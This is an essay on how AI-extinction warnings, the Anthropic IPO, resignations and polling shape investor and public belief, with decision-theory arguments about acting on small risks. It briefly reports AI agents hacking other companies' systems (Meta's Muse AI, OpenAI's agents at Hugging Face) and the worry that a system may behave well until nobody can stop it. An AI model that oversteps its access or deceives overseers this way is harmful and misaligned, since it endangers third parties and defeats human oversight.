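Anthropic's stock market listing was the first public test of whether AI companies gain by warning about their own products. Beforehand, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission. Investors showed no obvious reluctance. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)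 reports that they closed the first day, 19 November, just above $97, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

More than 90 pages of risks didn't frighten investors off, but that doesn't mean the risks attracted them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, which gave investors reason enough to buy. Analysts who expressed doubts that week questioned whether future returns would justify the cost of computing infrastructure, and hardly mentioned extinction.

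The shares rose again on the day Amodei announced the training delay, by 15.9 per cent to $106.45, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Amodei and six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, so they gained about $26 billion on paper that day.

Critics could call this criti-hype, because investors may have concluded that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. Investors may equally have thought that the delay would reduce the risk of a ruinous accident, or have been reacting to something else. The shares had been trading publicly for less than two weeks, and their price was very unstable. On the first day it fell 13 per cent between the opening trade and the close, with no warning or delay to explain it. A proper test would compare Anthropic's share price with the rest of the market on many days with warnings and many without, but there haven't been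 enough days yet. The September warnings came before the flotation, so their effect on the share price can't be measured.

Customers also seem untroubled by the warnings. In November 2025, CBS News found that 300,000 businesses were using Anthropic's models and that its emphasis on danger didn't seem to have hurt its income. Businesses may simply like a supplier that seems careful, whether or not they believe its product could destroy the world. The Pentagon, a large customer, did label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, as Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* recounts, but the two had clashed over military use of its models, not over forecasts of extinction.

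The clearest benefit is in recruitment. An AI company depends on a small number of researchers who could work almost anywhere, and many of them are worried about AI. A chief executive who shares their worry can hire them more easily. According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety. But this works only as long as researchers believe the chief executive, and Coxon resigned when he decided that the company wasn't acting on its warnings.

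### Companies that profit from reassurance

Nvidia has an interest in calming people down, because a slowdown would threaten its chip sales. La Gazette France's *Dangers de l'IA* reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the warnings at a press conference in Berlin on 22 October and said such scenarios flourish because they make headlines. During the same European tour, Nvidia promised to invest nearly 10 billion dollars in the continent's technology sector, and Huang urged Europe to move faster.

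Nvidia also opposes strict regulation and recommends that its customers buy its new system for confining AI agents that misbehave. The company therefore gains if people fear AI enough to buy protection but not enough to stop building it. It also profits from the alarmed side, because it was among the investors in a private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the flotation. Huang has since left the top job, but Nvidia's interests haven't changed.

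Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, also dismissed the September warnings. Meta has given away powerful AI models of its own for anyone to download, so it would lose from the restrictions on free models that Ng fears. In August, it disclosed that its Muse AI had hacked into another company during a security test. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had let the model reach the internet. That may well be accurate, but the explanation also suits a company with an interest in reassuring people, because it makes the problem sound like a wrong setting rather than a model that would attack a stranger's computers when given the chance.

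## The case for warning early, and what it costs to speak

Companies can profit from alarm and from reassurance, but a commentator who believes in the danger still has to decide whether to speak. Defenders of worst-case forecasts argue that warning can be right even when the disaster probably won't happen, because missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm. They add that several people gave up money or a position to speak, and that scientists often have more reason to play a danger down than to exaggerate it.

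### When a small danger justifies action

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a disaster that would cost L. Without the precaution the disaster has probability p, so the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it prevents:

C < p × L, which means p > C/L

If a precaution costs 1 and the disaster it prevents would cost 100, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. A government that faced a hundred unrelated dangers, each with a 2 per cent chance of happening, and took every precaution would spend 100 and prevent about two disasters, which would have cost 200. About 98 of the alarms would have been false, but the government would still have been right to act on all of them.

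In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price applies to AI the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, to avoid missing a real one, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

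Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, and its managers at 1 in 100,000. If losing the shuttle was, say, a thousand times as bad as a delay, the threshold for waiting was a 1 in 1,000 risk from the cold. A risk of 1 in 100 would have justified a delay, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not.

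Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI need far more certainty than people who raise it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, arguing that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule one out. His conclusion holds for precautions that cost little, such as research or making companies report accidents. The threshold for halting AI development is much higher, because C would include the medicines and income that people would go without. The threshold also rises if the precaution might fail. If it prevents the disaster only a quarter of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and a 2 per cent danger no longer justifies the precaution.

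### Acting now or waiting for a sign

Some sceptics accept the arithmetic but see no reason to act yet. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that the methods for making AI safe may take longer to develop than the AI itself, and compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. They also quote an opposing view from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing protections against a technology nobody understands to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

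The same numbers show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a clear sign of the disaster always appears shortly beforehand, and people can still take the precaution then, but it works only half the time. Waiting then has an expected cost of

0.02 × (1 + 0.5 × 100) = 1.02

Acting now costs 1, so the two options are almost equal. If the late precaution works nine times in ten, waiting costs only 0.22 and is much better. If no sign appears, waiting costs 2. Someone who expects AI to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones can therefore reasonably wait for clearer signs than the break-in at Hugging Face. Waiting isn't reasonable for Yudkowsky and Soares, because they think a dangerous system may behave well until nobody can stop it. Littman's point also matters, since a precaution designed too early may not work at all.

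### Why the threshold doesn't excuse exaggeration

A 2 per cent danger can be worth acting on, but that gives nobody who believes in 2 per cent a reason to say 50. Exaggerating is unnecessary if 2 per cent already justifies the precaution, and it leads people into a mistake if it doesn't. Suppose the precaution costs one listener 10 instead of 1, and the loss it would prevent is 100. She would take the precaution only if the danger were at least 10 per cent, so she would refuse at 2 per cent and agree at 50. A commentator who tells her 50 makes that choice for her, and she pays 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

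The best excuse for exaggerating is that audiences ignore small probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation openly. He said that scientists who want to reduce a danger need media coverage, so they have to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. His critics quote this as advice to exaggerate, but *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, gives the whole passage. Schneider goes on to say that each scientist must balance being effective with being honest, and adds, "I hope that means being both." LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on icy roads also counts against the excuse, because people made better decisions when they heard the probability.

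Signing a joint statement can also exaggerate a person's views, though less obviously. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter, starts from the premise that even the experts whom the Future of Life Institute approached personally didn't agree with every line. Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely could still reasonably sign, because a six-month delay might seem worthwhile to reduce a small risk. But readers saw thousands of names under an alarming text and couldn't tell who believed all of it. Signatories could have avoided this by adding a sentence of explanation.

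### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The probability needed to justify spending on protection falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify protection against almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky described it in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009, as a finite version of Pascal's argument that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. Even if the AI assigns only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do this, it should hand them over.

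Bostrom's own figures show how the problem arises for human extinction. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes his estimate that civilisation might one day support 10⁵² lives. He gave that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considered cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

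Bostrom gave a lower figure, a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, but either figure would outweigh every other cause on Earth.

Price answers that people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities, and the forecasts support him. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 is almost four billion times the AI's estimate of the mugger's threat. But the probability that matters for a decision is how much the precaution would change the risk. A law that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would be nothing like a mugging. But a single donation might change the risk by less than one in a billion, and then only the size of the stakes could justify the donation. It is also hard to tell whether such a small change would help or harm, since a donation that speeds up safety research could just as easily speed up AI.

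*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different rule for such choices, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. The rule settles few choices when they are considered in isolation. Paying 1 to avoid a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing gives a 98 per cent chance of losing nothing. But nobody knows how the rest of the world will turn out, and when this background uncertainty is large enough, many gambles with ordinary probabilities come to dominate their alternatives, while gambles that depend on minuscule chances of vast gains do not. The rule could therefore require a precaution against a 2 per cent danger while allowing the mugger's victim to refuse.

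Soares doesn't want to argue from small chances. In the LessWrong comments on his essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he says that people who fall back on "even a really small chance" do a lot of damage, because almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small. One commenter objected that Quintin Pope, a well-known sceptic who has written about Yudkowsky's arguments, had once put it at about 1 per cent, as far as the commenter could remember. Another pointed out that people constantly hear about unlikely things with enormous consequences, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes, and have learned to ignore them. That is a sensible habit, and many people will react the same way to a warning that rests only on the size of the stakes.

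### Paying to be believed

Anyone can post a frightening sentence for nothing. A costly signal is an act that is credible because it wouldn't pay someone who didn't believe the message. Let K be what speaking out costs, and B the money and fame it brings. Let V be the value that a worried person places on having warned others, which is close to zero for someone who isn't worried. The worried person speaks if B + V is greater than K, and the unworried person only if B is greater than K. So the act distinguishes the two when

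B < K < B + V

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. He refused, which according to Astral Codex Ten could have cost him $2 million in shares. He could have left and kept the shares by signing, so his refusal suggests that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI more than the money. The company later said it wouldn't take back departing employees' vested shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

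Coxon's sacrifice is real but harder to value. He told *Scoop* (Mills 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares vest after six, so he left with none. He would have qualified in early November, less than two weeks before the company's flotation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with people who raise the alarm once their money is safe. Mills notes that earlier leavers had worked for years and had presumably received their stock, but she doesn't say that anyone checked. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. He could have protected their value by criticising only Anthropic, but he called both companies irresponsible.

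Geoffrey Hinton risked his reputation more than his income by warning about AI. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, and he mentioned his age as one reason for going. He had little need of a salary, but many colleagues thought his claim foolish. He won a Nobel Prize the following year for much older work, and it has brought his warning more attention.

Speakers may also gain a good deal afterwards. An audience the size of Coxon's can lead to grants, a book or a job. Kokotajlo runs a non-profit whose scenario became a documentary with millions of views. Leaving a company need not rule out a later role there. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about 50 per cent, and now sits on OpenAI's board.

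The strength of the signal depends on the gain the speaker expected at the time. Earlier resignation posts by Sharma and Leike had drawn only a small fraction of Coxon's audience, so he had no reason to expect such a large one. Anyone who resigns now has seen how large his audience became. As the audience and funding for such warnings grow, the expected gain, B, rises, so a resignation in 2027 will be weaker evidence of sincerity than one in 2024, even if the person gives up just as many shares.

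Coxon gave up his shares, which is good evidence that someone inside the AI race was sincerely frightened by it, but it doesn't show that his fears were justified. People have given away their possessions for prophecies that failed. Coxon told Mills that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He didn't claim to have discovered a hidden danger.

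### Reasons to say less than one believes

The public notices people who suffer for speaking out but cannot count those who stay silent. Climate science has the best-documented case of experts saying less than they think. Critics had accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding, so Brysse and colleagues compared past projections with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The projections in the panel's first report were too high, but those in later reports were mostly accurate or too low.

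Brysse and colleagues call the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and are wary of emotion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. Statistical convention adds to this caution because it guards much more strictly against reporting an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. That makes sense in a laboratory, where a later experiment can find a missed effect, but when a danger has a low threshold for action, the stricter guard should be against missing it.

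Ridicule also makes scientists more cautious. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. No hole appeared, because the late winter was warmer than they expected, and the *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11 an Arctic hole did open, comparable with the Antarctic one in some years. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios had been worse than the published figures.

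The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar complaint from experience. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalls testifying that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. A lawyer for the car industry asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations. He also noticed that scientists who called John Mercer's early warning about the West Antarctic ice sheet alarmist seemed more authoritative than Mercer and did better at winning research money. After Hansen published a paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

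Other climate scientists doubt that there is a general bias. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence for least drama "weak tea" and lists scientists who made dramatic predictions with little basis, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He also says the theory is hard to refute, because reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg wrote that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

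Later estimates of sea level suggest that Hansen was right to think his colleagues too cautious, but that he overestimated the rise. In 2007 the IPCC left out the fast-moving parts of the ice sheets, because it could not model them, and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. Its 2021 report put the likely range at 0.28 to 1.01 metres, so the earlier figures had been too low. But Hansen's figure of about five metres, which he had suggested as a better guess than a steady trend, now looks much too high.

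For AI, the evidence of reticence consists mostly of people's accounts of one another. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction by AI at length, and suggested that the link with science fiction had put academics off. They listed the difficulty of talking about the danger as a danger in itself. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier survey with the same title as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's, calls the reaction "Terminator-aversion" and describes a fear that talk of AI risk would bring regulation, damage the field's reputation and set off another "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, six speakers claim that researchers and institutions censor themselves or deny risks that unsettle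 them, though this doesn't show that the claim is true.

Coxon's account is more specific because he had worked at both companies he described. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he accuses executives of softening their fears in public. He also writes that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risk, whereas Anthropic's staff understand it well and build the technology anyway because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, careful wording hides more fear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so outsiders can't interpret the same mild statement from each company in the same way.

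### Candour or moderation

People who believe in the danger also disagree about how plainly to say so. In his 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people should say what they believe, loudly and often. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that a future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

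Soares also thinks that mild demands make a grave warning look insincere. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares asks why people who really expected everyone to die would propose annual reports. He had advised the bill's drafters, some of whom are his friends, to name the threat of extinction and propose rules strong enough to meet it. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill should have been even milder. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were discussing regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for big companies, and concluded that they hadn't understood the danger.

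His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that doesn't try to sound moderate. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But the sample is tiny, and the pair got few replies from the famous people they emailed without an introduction. Most elected officials declined to comment, and those in Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. This suggests that officials will listen to a blunt warning but still see a risk in repeating it.

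One critic in the LessWrong discussion thought a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. In his view, Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares partly conceded the first point. As he remembered it, he had told the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate. The two sides were judging the bill by different results, so it is a poor test of whether candour persuades.

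Other participants distinguished speaking confidently from holding extreme views. One who disagrees with Soares on many subjects endorsed his advice to speak without shame, but said that the belief being voiced could just as well be that the threat is real and society should do more about it. By that standard, someone who believes in a 2 per cent danger can say so firmly. Soares complains that people who waver between a 25 and a 90 per cent danger sound unsure even that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, which they don't doubt. A participant who leans towards 25 replied that he couldn't honestly say only that the race should stop, because some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared that demand to the one made by Iranian leftists, who called for the end of the Shah's regime but couldn't choose what replaced it.

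Schmidt thinks that nobody can predict which approach will work, and that both have produced successes and backlashes in climate campaigning. Senator Cruz is an example from the AI debate. In the passage Soares quotes, Cruz warned that regulation would set America behind China, yet by September 2026 the risk itself alarmed him. Coxon had just given the kind of blunt warning Soares recommends, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so the critic's explanation fits Cruz's change of tone equally well.

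## What the forecasts do to public belief

Arguments about whether blunt warnings work tend to rest on how a few politicians reacted, but there is better evidence about the public. In experiments, people given worst-case forecasts became somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Polls taken throughout 2026 show widespread worry among Americans, but not how much of it the forecasts caused.

### Whether extinction headlines displace other worries

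*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction hypothesis on a total of 10,800 people. The first questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

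One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines and texts would differ in subject but not in tone. In February, participants rated how capable AI was of producing catastrophe, present harms and benefits. In May, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June, they rated capability, likelihood and impact together.

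The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms.

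| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Reliable after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | No |

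Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction hypothesis. It did not recur in June's larger sample, and the June estimate is precise enough to make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the experiments differed. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated only one present harm, whereas those in June rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

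In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as biased decisions, than a catastrophe for humanity. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe would be far worse, so the ratings probably express a general attitude more than a considered estimate.

The experiments tested five headlines on one occasion, so they can't show what years of coverage do. By 2024 the control group had already lived through the pause letter and the statement on extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of a few more headlines. Repetition might strengthen that effect, or people might get used to the warnings. The experiments also couldn't test the most plausible form of distraction, in which a newspaper leads with extinction and leaves out a story about, for example, a biased welfare algorithm. The extinction headlines replaced no other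 stories, because the control group read no news. The ratings also can't show whether lawmakers have neglected present harms.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a test of a much longer exposure. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 answered anonymous polls both before and after the event.

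The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean better describes how answers changed that evening, because the median exaggerates small shifts here, as it did in AI Impacts' survey.

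Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits Field's reading experiment, in which short texts barely changed the views of machine-learning researchers. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people surprised by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

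People who go to a talk about a book with that title aren't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a national poll in 2023. The study also had no comparison group, such as people at a lecture on another subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the case for it. Of the 129 people who answered the first poll, 40 have no matching second answer, and some of them may have skipped the second poll because they disliked the talk. That poll came straight after the event, so it doesn't show whether anyone was still more worried a month later.

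### Resignation and distrust

A frightening forecast could also make people give up. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

Most people don't seem resigned to superhuman AI. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that a majority of Americans expected someone to build it. Yet nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, and a single survey can't show whether a forecast made anyone more or less resigned. It does show that many people who expect superhuman AI still want the government to act.

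People can also share a fear without trusting those who voice it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Distrust may even add to the fear, because a dangerous technology is more worrying when people don't trust those who control it. To test how much the speaker matters, researchers could attribute the same forecast to an executive, an academic and an employee who had just resigned. If people find a warning more credible when the speaker has given something up to make it, the employee should persuade them most.

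### What the polls asked

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, who runs the statistics site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys that had recruited people at random. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their samples can be badly unrepresentative. (Hoes and Gilardi's volunteers are less of a problem, because an experiment compares groups drawn from the same pool.) All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. When the Pew Research Center included a middle answer, 37 per cent took it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited. Four of the five surveys had ended by late July, so the September warnings can't explain their results.

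Answers to questions about extinction varied even more. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of a Politico poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos.

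| Source | When | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Blaze | September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

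Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could be somewhat concerned and still think extinction is unlikely, so these answers needn't conflict. The 73 per cent measures concern, so campaigners misuse it when they quote it as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

Words for probability cause similar trouble. The Harvard survey labelled the range from 5 to 20 per cent "unlikely". Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent falls in that range, but a person who agreed with him might well have told Politico that the risk was moderate or significant. Giving the number might help, as it did in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment with icy roads. But people are familiar with ice, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction may mean very little to someone who has never had to act on one.

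Even after the September warnings, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of more ordinary dangers. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent that it would cause human extinction. Participants in the 2024 experiments had ranked the dangers in much the same order.

### Why the polls can't isolate the forecasts

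Polls from before and after Coxon's resignation and the forecasts that followed differ little, which suggests that these events did not change many minds. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming a similar number in August, a gap that large would appear about one time in eight even if nobody had changed their mind. Yet 69 per cent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

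The share of people who think AI is developing too fast hasn't surged either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, it was 64 per cent, while 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The two polls aren't strictly comparable because Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did.

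Public opinion changed sharply once. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 since. The rise followed the launch of ChatGPT and coincided with the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction. Within a few months, Americans could try a chatbot and hear that it might take their jobs and that its successors might kill them. A yearly poll can't show which of these worried them.

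Fear of job losses probably contributes to public pessimism about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But YouGov (2025) reported that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, while fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. Real incidents may be another cause, since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two months before Coxon resigned.

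It is even harder to tell how people's own use of AI affects their views of it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34 per cent of heavy users viewed AI negatively, compared with 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who like it may use it more. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. But wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). This may be because people there hear more forecasts of catastrophe, or because more of them have office jobs that AI could replace.

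Politics affects how people receive the forecasts. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups heard the same warnings over those three years, but conservatives also had a president from their own side who favoured fast development and called the danger a hoax.

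Researchers could separate some of these causes by interviewing the same people repeatedly. They could also look for a survey that was under way when Coxon resigned on 8 September and compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after.

### From worry to votes

Voters who expect extinction from AI rarely rank AI among their top political issues. In Jain's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. 25 per cent thought extinction likely and didn't list AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, and the poll predates September, but the belief seems to have had almost no effect on voters' priorities.

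Later polls suggest that AI still wasn't a settled political issue in the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But when it asked which party would handle seven issues better, 16 per cent had no opinion on AI, compared with at most 6 per cent on any other issue. It is easy for voters to prefer a candidate who supports stricter rules until they disagree with that candidate about health care. Where AI did become a campaign issue, local grievances were part of the reason. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reports, from the *Washington Post*, that AI and the building of data centres became important issues in close races in Ohio and Michigan.

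People act on their worry even less as customers. In the October poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

Support for regulation is much broader. In September, 86 per cent of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Much of this support predates the September warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 per cent thought early in the year that the government had done too little. Stronger measures have less support. Politico found 48 per cent in favour of a pause and 31 per cent against, and CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

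Extinction may also be a poor subject for recruiting supporters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, although existential risk came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had little reason to want this result.

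The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. It also averaged responses from the public, most of whom do neither, whereas a campaign may need only a few thousand determined people, like the viewers who emailed their representatives after the Siliconversations video. A message can rank last on average and still persuade those people to write.

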